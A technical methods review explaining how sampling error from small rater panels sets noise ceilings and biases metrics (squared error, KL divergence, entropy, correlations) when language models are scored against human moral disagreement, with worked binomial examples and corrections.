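# Noise ceilings when human moral disagreement is estimated from few raters

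## Vote splits, population splits and the noise ceiling

Many studies test whether a language model reproduces the way people divide over a moral question. Researchers usually estimate that division from a handful of verdicts per question, so the estimate is noisy. Even a model that predicted human opinion perfectly would show some mismatch with the data. The noise ceiling is the best score such a model could be expected to get.

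For *SCRUPLES*, a large collection of everyday moral judgments, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) paired actions at random and asked five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers which action in each pair was less ethical. A typical pair was telling a mother and grandmother to quieten their toddler in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers chose the library action.

A 5–0 vote suggests that most people would give the same answer, but it is weak evidence that everyone would. If one person in five would choose the other answer, five randomly chosen people would still vote 5–0 for the majority answer about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

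A rater is a person who gives one verdict or rating on one item. The vote split is the set of observed shares, here 100% and 0%. The population split is the set of shares that would result if everyone in a stated population judged the item. If a share p of the population would choose a verdict and k of n raters choose it, the observed share is k/n. The sampling error is the difference between k/n and p, which arises only because researchers asked a few people instead of everyone. A plug-in estimate is any quantity calculated as if k/n were p.

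The population needs stating because more votes reduce only sampling error. Lourie and colleagues screened their workers for how well they agreed with other workers, so a thousand more votes would give a precise estimate of opinion among workers who pass that screen, but not among Americans or people in general. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) states the usual assumption that the raters represent the population, so each verdict is like the toss of a coin whose bias matches the population's split. The verdicts should also be independent, which is plausible for workers who answer alone but less so for the other half of *SCRUPLES*, which takes its verdicts from replies on Reddit, where people can read earlier replies before they post.

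### Why compare whole splits

A question that divides people 51 to 49 has the same majority verdict as one that divides them 99 to 1. That would hardly matter if all disagreement came from carelessness, but people often disagree on moral questions for good reasons. In those cases, a model should get the size of the minority right as well as the majority verdict.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that scoring against the majority verdict can mislead. They used questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human votes on each, and tested a predictor that output the observed vote shares. They scored it with a standard calibration test, which checks whether a predictor that is 80% confident matches the majority verdict 80% of the time. The vote-share predictor had an error of 0.25, while RoBERTa, an ordinary trained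 language model, had an error of 0.14. The vote-share predictor had a higher error because it always matched the majority verdict but reported confidence well below 100%.

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) keep every verdict on their moral dilemmas for the same reason. They use 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit with 51,776 verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", about 32 per dilemma, and compare the share of "acceptable" verdicts from people with the share from a model.

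### Measures of mismatch

Suppose 60% of a population would call an act wrong, 40% would call it acceptable, and a model's answer is exactly 60/40. The model is then an oracle for this item, a hypothetical predictor that knows the population split but not how the sampled raters will vote. The table gives the model's score for three possible results of a vote by five raters, where v is the share of votes a verdict received and m is the share the model gave it. Logarithms are natural.

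| Measure | Calculation | 3 wrong, 2 acceptable | 4 wrong, 1 acceptable | 5 wrong, 0 acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference in shares | gap between v and m for "wrong" | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Total variation distance | half the sum of the gaps over all verdicts | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Squared error | square of the gap for "wrong" | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Cross-entropy | −Σ v ln m | 0.673 | 0.592 | 0.511 |
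| KL divergence | Σ v ln(v/m) | 0 | 0.092 | 0.511 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | average KL divergence of v and m from their midpoint | 0 | 0.024 | 0.164 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | square root of the line above | 0 | 0.155 | 0.405 |

The model made no mistake in any column. Apart from cross-entropy, every number above zero is pure sampling error.

With two verdicts, total variation equals the absolute difference in shares, so the separate term is needed only when there are three or more options. Squared error penalizes large gaps disproportionately. Unlike these measures, cross-entropy can improve as the votes move away from the truth, because it equals KL divergence plus the entropy of the votes (their own unpredictability), and unanimous votes have no entropy. A cross-entropy of 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without the oracle's score on the same data.

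KL divergence depends on the direction. For the 5–0 result, it is 0.511 from the votes to the model but infinite from the model to the votes, because the model puts 40% on a verdict that received no votes. Small panels often leave a verdict without votes. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing both splits with their midpoint, so it is symmetric and always finite. Some papers report the divergence and others its square root, the distance. In the table, 0.024 is the divergence and 0.155 the distance for the same mismatch, so comparing papers requires knowing which one each used. It also requires knowing whether they took logarithms to base 2, which makes the divergence about 1.44 times as large as with natural logarithms.

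### Two noise ceilings

The term "noise ceiling" is commonly used in brain-imaging research. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* defines it as the expected score of the true model, meaning the one that generated the data. Under this definition, the ceiling is a property of the test data and is the same for every model tested. A model that reaches it may still be wrong, but according to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, it can no longer be rejected using the data at hand, and only more data could reveal its remaining faults.

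For moral verdicts, the oracle ceiling is the score the oracle can expect against the votes. For errors and divergences, where lower is better, this score is a minimum, called the noise floor. As the number of raters grows, the floor for total variation falls to zero, but the floor for cross-entropy falls only to the entropy of the population split.

The ceiling also depends on what the model has to predict. In *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions*, Snoek, Jack and colleagues (2023) tested how well models predict which emotion each individual person sees in an animated face. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.68 and the ceiling averaged 0.88. Adding participants would not raise this ceiling to 1, because different people label the same face differently. When the target is instead the share of people who choose each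 label, an oracle's match to the observed shares becomes as close as one likes with enough raters.

Many papers instead use the score of people against other people as their reference. The cleanest version is the panel ceiling, the score that a second group of raters, of the same size and from the same population, would get against the first. This score is worse than the oracle's because the second group has its own sampling error. Its squared error is, on average, exactly twice the oracle's.

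For correlations, the gap depends on reliability, the share of the variation in measured values that reflects real differences between items. If a panel's averages have reliability ρ, a second panel's averages will correlate with them at about ρ, and the oracle will correlate with them at about √ρ. With ρ = 0.64, the two correlations are about 0.64 and 0.80.

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, checked this relation by simulation. He generated true essay scores, added random error to simulate two raters, and measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and penalizes large disagreements most. At the highest noise level, the two raters agreed with each other at 0.48, while an ideal model that knew the true scores reached 0.80 against their average. A model at 0.65 would have passed the human benchmark while still falling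 well short of 0.80. Uto also derives an intermediate target for a model meant to replace one rater. This target, the agreement expected between a model with as much error as that rater and the average of two raters, was 0.56.

The same gap appears in moral data. On the paired actions, Lourie and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.804 for people and estimate 0.846 for the oracle. (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 1.) On the longer Reddit stories, the scores are 0.490 and 0.707. The oracle estimates rest on a statistical model of the votes, but the Reddit gap is so wide that it is unlikely to come from the estimator alone.

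A model can legitimately beat the panel ceiling, and this isn't evidence of superhuman judgment. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an automated judge rated the same items. The judge correlated 0.698 with the average of the four, while each person correlated between 0.587 and 0.657 with the average of the other three. Each rater has personal quirks that a good predictor of the average lacks, and the judge also had a slightly easier target, an average of four ratings instead of three. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026) warns against the same misreading. Its automated system landed within one point of the raters' mean 93.4% of the time, while two raters landed within one point of each other 71.5% of the time, but agreement with a mean and agreement between two raters are different quantities.

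The opposite mistake is to treat agreement between people as a limit on how well any model can do. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) does so with a split-half comparison, which divides the raters at random into two groups and measures how far the groups differ. For ratings of how arousing an image is, the two halves correlated at 0.69 in one dataset, and the paper takes that as the bound. Taken at face value, 0.69 implies a reliability of about 0.82 for the full panel, so an oracle would correlate with the full panel's average at about 0.90. This correction strengthens the paper's conclusion that the best model falls short on arousal.

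No model can beat the oracle ceiling on average when scored by squared error or cross-entropy. A model that seems to has probably been lucky, has seen the votes in training, or is being compared with a ceiling that was estimated too low. A model can beat the oracle on absolute difference or total variation. For example, if 90% of the population agree on an item and five raters vote, the oracle's average absolute difference is 0.118. A predictor that puts 100% on the majority side averages 0.100, because a unanimous vote is the most common result. Models that give the same answer nearly every time can gain a little from this on lopsided items, but they lose far more on divided ones.

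### Getting a split out of a model

Human shares come from counting people, but there are several ways to get shares from a single model. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares three on survey questions: reading the probabilities the model assigns to each answer option as its next word, having it write a sequence of 30 simulated answers, and asking it to state the proportions directly ("A: 25%, B: 20%" and so on).

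The choice of method changed the results a great deal. GPT-4's average total variation distance from the human shares was 0.229 with stated proportions, 0.278 with the sequence and 0.550 with next-word probabilities. A guess that every option is equally popular scored 0.363, so GPT-4 was clearly better than that guess with the first two methods and much worse with the third. Next-word probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two options.

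Sampling answers adds noise on the model's side. Meister and colleagues drew 30 answers from the true human shares and found an average total variation of 0.115 from those shares, about half of their best model's total score of 0.226. The same noise arises when researchers put one question to the model many times and count the answers. Russo and colleagues ask the model once for each human verdict, so even a model whose answers were random draws from the exact population split could do no better than a second human panel. The panel ceiling is therefore the right one for their measure. With several hundred answers per item, the model's own noise becomes small and the oracle ceiling applies.

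Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, made this comparison on moral questions, using ratings of 144 scenarios from 727 Americans on a scale from −4 to 4. They asked each model 500 times for a rating, and separately asked it once to describe how people's ratings would spread. Repeated sampling was consistently among the weakest methods. Qwen-3-32B was the exception to the general pattern, since its stated proportions were usable on only 81 of the 144 scenarios and fitted those poorly.

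Some of that advantage probably comes from asking a different question, not just from less noise. In the scenario study, repeated sampling elicited a model's own moral rating of the scenario, while the other prompts elicited its forecast of other people's ratings. A model can forecast well and still give the same rating 500 times. The appropriate method depends on whether a study measures how well a model can predict human disagreement or how its own answers vary.

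### Why panels are small

Datasets have few raters per item mainly because ratings cost money. Lourie and colleagues call it "prohibitively expensive" to collect enough verdicts per item to measure the population split directly. They instead gathered five per pair of actions, with five more for the pairs they used in testing. Their Reddit stories have a median of eight verdicts. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) use 107,620 online comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. Doubling the raters to ten would take another 538,100 ratings. Expert time costs more. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) put the staff cost of having specialists code 41 research papers, with at least two people on each, at about €6,300.

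Budgets shape the usual number of raters. Most panels in this literature have between three and ten. Essay-scoring benchmarks commonly have two, and *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which proposes a procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human raters, recommends at least three.

Researchers with a fixed budget have tended to spend it on more items rather than more raters per item. Homan and colleagues think this is often a mistake when the aim is to compare two models. In their simulations, five to ten responses per item were frequently too few for a reliable comparison, and as many as 100 per item could work better for the same total number of responses. Panels that large exist, but they cover few items. The dataset of sentence pairs that Baan and colleagues used has 100 votes on each of 4,645 items, and Lourie and colleagues had 1,000 additional workers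 judge only 20 of their 10,000 pairs.

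## How far a split from five or ten raters strays from the population

Take a question on which 70% of a population would call an act wrong and 30% would call it acceptable, and suppose researchers ask five people picked at random. The number who answer "wrong" follows the binomial distribution. The probability that exactly k of n raters choose a verdict with population share p is

P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

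where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n.

If 70% of a population would judge an act "wrong" and 30% "acceptable", a random panel of five votes unanimously for "wrong" with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%. It votes 4–1 for "wrong" with probability 36% and 3–2 with probability 31%. In the remaining 16% of panels, most raters choose "acceptable", the minority view in the population. A panel of five can't split 70/30 because its shares move in steps of 20 points, so even an oracle that predicts exactly 70/30 misses every vote by at least 10 points.

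### The size of the average miss

A single vote counts as 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent votes keeps the mean and divides the variance by n, so the vote share v has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that this also holds when raters have no settled opinion. Each rater can have their own probability of choosing a verdict, and p is then the average of those probabilities over the population. For a given p, votes from five different people are equally noisy whether the population holds firm, opposing views or wavers.

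The average absolute miss has an exact formula too, which goes back to Abraham de Moivre. Elezović (2026), in *Local binomial expansions with an Appell shift*, gives a short proof. If ν is np rounded up to a whole number, then

average of |v − p| = 2ν(1 − p) · P(ν) / n

For five raters and an item that splits the population 70/30, np is 3.5 and ν is 4, so the average miss is 2 × 4 × 0.3 × 0.360 / 5 = 0.173. For ten raters, ν is 7 and the average miss is 2 × 7 × 0.3 × 0.267 / 10 = 0.112. The table gives the average miss for other panel sizes.

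| Raters | Unanimous for the majority side | Wrong majority | Average absolute miss of an oracle | Average squared miss of an oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 22% | 0.206 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 17% | 16% | 0.173 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 3% | 5%, plus 10% ties | 0.112 | 0.021 |
| 32 | under 0.1% | 0.5%, plus 0.9% ties | 0.065 | 0.0066 |
| 100 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.036 | 0.0021 |

The average gap between the raters' split and the population's shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of raters, so halving it takes about four times as many people. With 32 raters, about as many as Russo and colleagues had per dilemma, the gap still averages 6.5 percentage points.

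The formula √(2p(1 − p)/(πn)) approximates the average distance between the raters' split and the population's. For a 70/30 item, it gives 0.164 with five raters, which is slightly too low, and 0.116 with ten, which is slightly too high. The direction of the error varies because the exact value depends on how far np lies below the next whole number, and Elezović shows that this distance keeps oscillating as n grows. The average distance between the two splits is largest for evenly divided items, at about 0.4/√n. The approximation fails for near-unanimous items. With a 99/1 item and five raters, it gives 0.036, almost twice the true value of 0.019.

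Questions with more than two options have higher floors. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026), a comparison of model forecasts with the real survey answers of demographic groups, uses the same approximation for total variation:

average total variation ≈ ½ · √(2/(πn)) · Σ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

With four equally popular options, a perfect forecast scores about 0.15 against 20 respondents and 0.07 against 100. In simulations, the formula was within 4% of the exact value down to 20 respondents. Below that, the exact binomial is safer. With five raters and the same four options, it gives 0.32, a very large mismatch for a forecast with no error.

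The floor also distorts comparisons between items or groups with different numbers of raters. In the survey study, groups that share three traits are smaller than groups that share one, so they look harder to predict even if the model forecasts both equally well. A moral dataset in which some items have five votes and others fifty has the same problem. Survey weights make it worse, because respondents with large weights dominate the average. In that study, 100 weighted respondents were about as informative as 50 to 55 unweighted ones.

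### Removing the noise from squared error

Squared error is the easiest measure to correct. Let m be the share that the model gives a verdict. The gap between m and the vote share v has two parts, m − v = (m − p) + (p − v). When we square this and average over all the panels that researchers might have drawn, the cross term disappears, because v equals p on average. This leaves

average of (m − v)² = (m − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

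The first term is the model's true squared gap. The second is the variance of the vote share, which is the same for every model.

Nobody knows p, so the second term needs an estimate. The obvious choice, v(1 − v)/n, is slightly too small. The average of v(1 − v) is p(1 − p) minus the variance of v, which comes to p(1 − p)(n − 1)/n. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n fixes this exactly:

unbiased estimate of (m − p)² = (m − v)² − v(1 − v)/(n − 1)

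The next table applies the formula to an oracle that predicts 70/30 against five raters. The true gap is zero.

| Vote (wrong–acceptable) | Probability | Squared gap | Amount subtracted | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 16.8% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 4–1 | 36.0% | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| 3–2 | 30.9% | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| 2–3 | 13.2% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 1–4 | 2.8% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
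| 0–5 | 0.2% | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Average | | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0 |

Two thirds of the panels give a negative corrected gap, although a true squared distance cannot be negative. The estimate is only meant to be right on average, which requires negative values to cancel positive ones. Rounding the negative values up to zero would bring back a bias of 0.026, more than half of what the correction removed, so they should stay in until the averaging over items is done.

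*Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (Mimori, Sasada and colleagues, 2020) derives this correction for medical images on which experts disagree. With several possible labels, the formula is applied to each label and the results are summed. The paper tests the correction on a perfect predictor, with each item's true probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and two or five labels per item. Although the predictor makes no errors, the uncorrected squared gap for one label's share should average 0.083 with two labels and 0.033 with five. The corrected estimate came much closer to zero, even with two labels. The correction can't be computed with only one label per item, because n − 1 is then zero.

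Adding items doesn't remove the bias. With ten thousand items and five votes each, the estimate is very precise but still about 0.04 too high. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) addresses the same problem in measuring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, where the noisy quantities are the average outcomes within bins of similar predictions. Its debiased estimator also has a count minus one in the denominator, and the paper traces the idea to older work in meteorology. The biases of the bins add up while their random errors partly cancel, so the uncorrected estimator needs samples in proportion to the number of bins, and the corrected one needs them in proportion to the square root of that number.

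The survey study subtracts v(1 − v)/n rather than v(1 − v)/(n − 1). This leaves at most 5% of the noise term uncorrected with at least 20 respondents per group, but would leave 20% with five raters.

Because the noise term is the same for every model, it doesn't change which of two models has the lower squared error on average. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about a different noisy target, a model's rate of correct answers to a question, estimated from repeated attempts. The noise does change the ratio between errors. If two models have true squared gaps of 0.01 and 0.04, the second gap is four times as large, but against five votes on items that split 70/30, their expected scores are 0.052 and 0.082, a ratio of about 1.6.

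Absolute error and total variation have no exact correction of this kind. The survey study subtracts the expected floor from the observed total variation and acknowledges that this overcorrects when the true error is large compared with the noise. Suppose five raters judge an item on which the population splits 70/30, and a model predicts 90/10, a true gap of 0.20. The model's average absolute difference from the raters' split is 0.234. Subtracting the floor of 0.173 leaves 0.061, less than a third of the true gap. Correcting squared error instead gives 0.082 − 0.042 = 0.040, whose square root is the true gap of 0.20. Researchers who want a corrected distance from small panels are better off correcting squared error over many items and then taking the square root.

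### Two panels, and models that answer by sampling

A second panel's squared error is twice the oracle's because two sampling errors are at work. The second panel's share u varies around p with the same variance as v, and the two errors are independent, so their variances add:

average of (u − v)² = 2p(1 − p)/n

On the 70/30 item, the average squared difference is 0.084 between two panels of five and 0.042 between one panel and the oracle. The average absolute difference increases proportionally less, from 0.173 with the oracle to 0.223 with a second panel, because it grows roughly with the square root of the variance.

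Comparing two halves of a single panel exaggerates the noise even more, because each half has only half the raters. Two random halves of a panel of ten differ by 0.223 on average, almost exactly twice the full panel's average distance of 0.112 from the population split. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* derives the same factor of two for total variation and checks it on real survey data, where the observed differences between halves were 1 to 2% larger than predicted.

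A model's split is noisy in the same way when researchers estimate it by asking the model r times and counting the answers. If w is the model's observed share, the average of (w − v)² is the true squared gap plus both variances, and the unbiased estimate subtracts a term for each side:

(w − v)² − v(1 − v)/(n − 1) − w(1 − w)/(r − 1)

The term for the model comes from weather forecasting, where a simulation is run several times and the forecast is the share of runs that produce rain. Ferro (2014) shows in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* that leaving the term out rewards overconfidence. Suppose the chance of rain is one in four and a forecaster can make only one run. If that run has the correct one-in-four chance of showing rain, the average squared error is 0.375, whereas always forecasting dry weather gives 0.25. With two runs, the best strategy is still never to forecast rain, and with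 eight it is to give each run a 21% chance of showing rain. The corrected score is best when the simulated chance equals the real one. Ferro also proves that no useful fair score exists for a single run, so the correction can't be made with only one sampled answer per item.

In comparisons between models and people, the uncorrected score favors a model that always repeats its most likely answer over one that reproduces human variety, because only the second incurs a noise penalty. For the first, w(1 − w) = 0.

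Drawing more answers shrinks the model's term only if the draws are independent. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) calculates the expected error for panels of 500 simulated respondents. For an option that half of them should choose, a perfectly calibrated simulation still misses by about 1.8 percentage points on average. But one panel had only 57 distinct prompts, and if the effective sample size is 57, the expected error rises to 5.3 points.

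### Why entropy reads too low and KL divergence too high

Entropy measures how divided people are. For two verdicts it runs from 0 bits, when everyone agrees, to 1 bit for an even split. The plug-in estimate, computed directly from the panel's split, is too low on average for small panels. If the population is split 50/50, 62.5% of random panels of five vote 3–2 one way or the other, which gives an estimate of 0.971 bits. Another 31.25% vote 4–1, which gives 0.722 bits, and the remaining 6.25% are unanimous, which gives zero. The average estimate is 0.83 bits, below the true value of 1. For other splits, some panels give estimates that are too high, but the average is still too low because the entropy curve bends downward.

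*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the approximate size of this bias. With K possible verdicts and n raters, the plug-in estimate is too low by about (K − 1)/(2n) nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). For two verdicts and five raters this gives 0.10 nats, compared with an exact shortfall of 0.116 nats for the 50/50 item. The bias grows with the number of options. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimates it at around 1 bit when three raters choose among five to ten emotion labels in real use.

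The shortfall in entropy is also the amount by which noise inflates KL divergence. KL divergence from the votes to a model is cross-entropy minus vote entropy. Cross-entropy is linear in the votes, so it is right on average and needs no correction. The vote entropy is too low on average, and subtracting a number that is too small leaves a result that is too large:

average KL(votes to model) = KL(population to model) + entropy shortfall

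Estimating the split from a small sample of raters adds the same amount to every model's average KL, including that of the oracle, whose true KL is zero. On the 70/30 item, the oracle's average KL is 0.210 nats with three raters, 0.120 with five, 0.055 with ten and 0.005 with a hundred. The approximation (K − 1)/(2n) gives 0.167, 0.100, 0.050 and 0.005, so it is good from about ten raters upward and too small below that.

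The Miller correction, also known as Miller–Madow, adds (K − 1)/(2n) to the plug-in entropy. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) describes the original version, in which K is the known number of categories, and an adaptation for unknown K, which counts only the categories that appear in the sample. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) gives the adaptation as the standard form. Researchers normally know K for moral verdicts because they wrote the answer options. The table shows average entropy in bits for five raters and two verdicts.

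| Population split | True entropy | Plug-in | Miller, verdicts observed | Miller, both verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.000 | 0.832 | 0.968 | 0.977 |
| 70/30 | 0.881 | 0.709 | 0.828 | 0.853 |
| 90/10 | 0.469 | 0.316 | 0.375 | 0.460 |
| 99/1 | 0.081 | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.180 |

Counting both verdicts works better for divided items but fails when nearly everyone agrees, because it adds 0.144 bits even to a unanimous vote. Counting only observed verdicts adds nothing to unanimous votes, so it does not correct items where the sample happened to miss a small minority. Both can give impossible values for individual items, such as 1.115 bits for a 3–2 vote. In a dataset with many lopsided items, the corrected average can easily be further from the truth than the plug-in average. Later estimators that share information across items are designed to avoid this.

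If the aim is only to measure how divided people are, the probability that two randomly chosen people disagree is a simpler choice. The share of rater pairs who gave different verdicts is an unbiased estimate of it, and is one of the measures that Mimori and colleagues generalize. A 3–2 vote has 6 disagreeing pairs out of 10, a 4–1 vote has 4, and a 5–0 vote has none. For a 50/50 item, the expected share across random panels of five is exactly 0.5, the true value.

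Entropy also takes more raters to recover than the vote shares do. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) trained models on vote splits from panels of different sizes, for a task with three possible labels, and measured how much of the benefit of 100 votes per item each panel size achieved. Three raters gave 81% of the improvement in KL but only 51% of the improvement in how well the model's entropy tracked human entropy across items. Twenty raters gave 94% and 89%. KL depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few votes are enough to estimate fairly well. These figures describe training, where noise in individual items partly averages out, so they don't show that three votes are nearly enough for scoring a model.

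### Verdicts that nobody chose

When a verdict gets no votes, the KL divergence from the model to the votes is infinite. This happens in 17% of panels of five on the 70/30 item, and a single such item makes the average over the whole dataset infinite. The KL divergence from the votes to the model stays finite in these cases, but it becomes infinite if a model gives exactly zero probability to a verdict that a rater chose. Models that give forecasts as round percentages sometimes do this.

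A common repair adds a small constant, called a pseudo-count, to the count of every verdict before computing the shares. This amounts to assuming a Dirichlet prior over the population split. The result depends heavily on the constant. For a 5–0 vote and an oracle that predicts 70/30, adding 1 to each count turns the vote into 6/7 and 1/7, and the KL from oracle to votes is 0.08. Adding 0.5 gives 0.20, and adding 0.01 gives 1.26. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* warns that a badly chosen constant can make an entropy estimate worse than no correction. When a paper reports KL with an unexplained smoothing constant, that constant in effect sets the reported KL on every unanimous item.

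*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020) collected 100 votes on each sentence pair and used Jensen-Shannon distance as its main measure. This distance is always finite, but sampling noise still affects it. For the 70/30 item and five raters, an oracle's average distance is 0.15 with natural logarithms and 0.18 with base 2.

### The ceiling on correlations

Many studies report the correlation across items between the model's shares and the human shares, rather than comparing splits item by item. Sampling error affects this correlation differently, because the effect depends on how large the noise is relative to the real differences between items.

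With n raters, sampling error adds the average of p(1 − p)/n to the variance of the vote shares, so their reliability is

ρₙ = Var(p) / (Var(p) + average of p(1 − p)/n)

This formula explains why a second panel correlates with the first at ρₙ and an oracle does so at √ρₙ. The sampling errors of two separate panels are unrelated, so their shares vary together only because both depend on p. Their covariance is Var(p), and dividing by the total variance gives a correlation of ρₙ. An oracle predicts p itself, so its covariance with a panel's shares is also Var(p), but only one of the two standard deviations in the denominator includes sampling noise. The correlation is therefore √ρₙ, which is known as the square-root rule. More generally, a model whose predictions correlate with the population splits at r will correlate with the panel's shares at r√ρₙ, an effect known as attenuation.

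The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the number of raters. If one rater has reliability ρ₁, then n raters have

ρₙ = nρ₁ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ₁)

If the two halves of a panel correlate at r, the reliability of the full panel is 2r/(1 + r).

Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated a noise ceiling from few raters in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*. They built a system that estimates from street photographs how safe a place feels, then collected 3,669 ratings of 494 images on a five-point scale. Half the images had five ratings or fewer. They randomly split each image's raters into halves, correlated the two sets of averages, and repeated this 2,000 times. The mean correlation was 0.356. The Spearman–Brown formula converts that to a reliability of 0.525 for the full panels, and the ceiling is its square root, 0.725. The paper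 reports 0.737, but the difference is too small to matter here.

The system's correlation with the average ratings was 0.262. Dividing by the ceiling gives an estimated correlation of 0.355 with what the population would say. Noise in the ratings therefore explains part of the shortfall, but most of it comes from the system. Parkinson and colleagues also project a ceiling of 0.87 with twenty ratings per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.37 with one, so even a perfect model would look mediocre when tested against single ratings.

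For yes-or-no verdicts, the beta-binomial model gives reliability a particularly simple form. It assumes that the population splits follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. If μ = a/(a + b) is the average share, then the variance of p is μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1), and the average of p(1 − p) is μ(1 − μ)(a + b)/(a + b + 1). Putting these into the definition of reliability cancels almost everything:

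ρₙ = n / (n + a + b)

The sum a + b is therefore the number of raters at which half the variation in vote shares comes from real differences between items. When a + b is large, the items have similar population shares, so telling them apart takes many raters per item. Street images with a single-rating reliability of 0.138 behave like yes-or-no items with a + b of about 6.

Under this formula, the ceiling depends on the set of items as well as the panel size. If the population splits are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, then a = b = 1, and five raters give a reliability of 0.71 and a ceiling of 0.85. If the researchers chose only contested questions, with most splits between 35/65 and 65/35, then a and b are about 5, and five raters give a reliability of 0.33 and a ceiling of 0.58. A model that correlates at 0.6 with the population splits in both datasets would score 0.51 on the first and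 0.35 on the second. Readers would probably conclude that models do worse on hard moral questions, but the difference would come entirely from noise in the votes.

Sampling error can also make models seem to flatten human differences, because it widens the spread of vote shares. If the population splits are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their standard deviation is 0.289, but that of the vote shares from five raters is 0.342. A model with exactly the right spread would therefore seem to understate it by 15%. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) corrects for this in survey data from many societies. It splits the respondents into halves and estimates the real spread from the covariance between the halves, which contains only the variation that both share. Its average correlation ceiling was 0.90, so about a fifth (1 − 0.90²) of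 the variation between societies in the survey averages was sampling noise. To account for noise in the model's ratings, the study also divides the correlation by the square root of the model's own reliability. This fails for scenarios on which a model gives every society the same rating, so the study leaves those out of the corrected average.

*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) tested several estimators on synthetic data with a known noise ceiling. The split-half estimator with the Spearman–Brown step overestimated the ceiling when there were few repetitions and the true ceiling was low. The bias vanished as the number of repetitions grew. Datasets of divisive moral questions with five raters roughly match the conditions that produced this bias, so their published ceilings may be somewhat too high, which would make models look further from the ceiling than they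 are.

### Sorting items by how much the raters agreed

Researchers often want to know whether a model does worse on contested questions, so they sort the items by observed agreement and score each group separately. With small panels, many items end up in the wrong group.

Suppose again that the population splits are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and that five people rate each item. Then all six possible counts are equally common, so a third of the items get a unanimous vote. On average, 86% (6/7) of the population agrees with the panel on those items, but on about a quarter of them (0.8⁶ = 26%), more than 20% of the population disagrees. If the researchers asked five new people about each unanimous item, only 55% of the items would get the same unanimous vote. Conversely, on about 12% of the items with a 3–2 vote, more than 80% of the population gives the same answer.

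On the unanimous items, an oracle predicts 86% on average where the votes show 100%, so it seems to underestimate consensus. A crude model that gives 100% to the majority side scores perfectly on the same items. Anyone who takes these results at face value will prefer the crude model and wrongly conclude that the oracle can't recognize clear-cut cases.

The unbiased correction for squared error doesn't help here, because it is right only on average over all the votes an item might have received, and sorting items by their votes breaks that condition. With the evenly spread splits, the oracle's corrected squared gap is +0.036 on unanimous items, −0.007 on 4–1 items and −0.029 on 3–2 items. It should be zero in each group, but it is zero only when averaged over the whole dataset.

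The remedy is to sort items with some of the raters and score them with the others. The scoring votes played no part in the sorting, so their errors are unrelated to the group an item landed in, and the corrections work again. Inoshita also splits the raters, to keep the ceiling from fitting noise in the votes used for scoring. Half of each item's raters estimate the ceiling and the other half score the classifier, with any odd rater going to the estimating half. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* likewise recommends confirming results on split samples by default. Splitting five raters leaves three and two, which is enough for the squared-error correction but makes the sorting even rougher, so some truly mixed items will still land among the unanimous ones.

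## Testing whether a mismatch exceeds chance

If a model predicts that 50% of people would call an act wrong and all five raters call it wrong, the gap is 50 points. But five raters drawn at random from an evenly split population will all agree, in one direction or the other, one time in sixteen, so the vote is weak evidence against the model.

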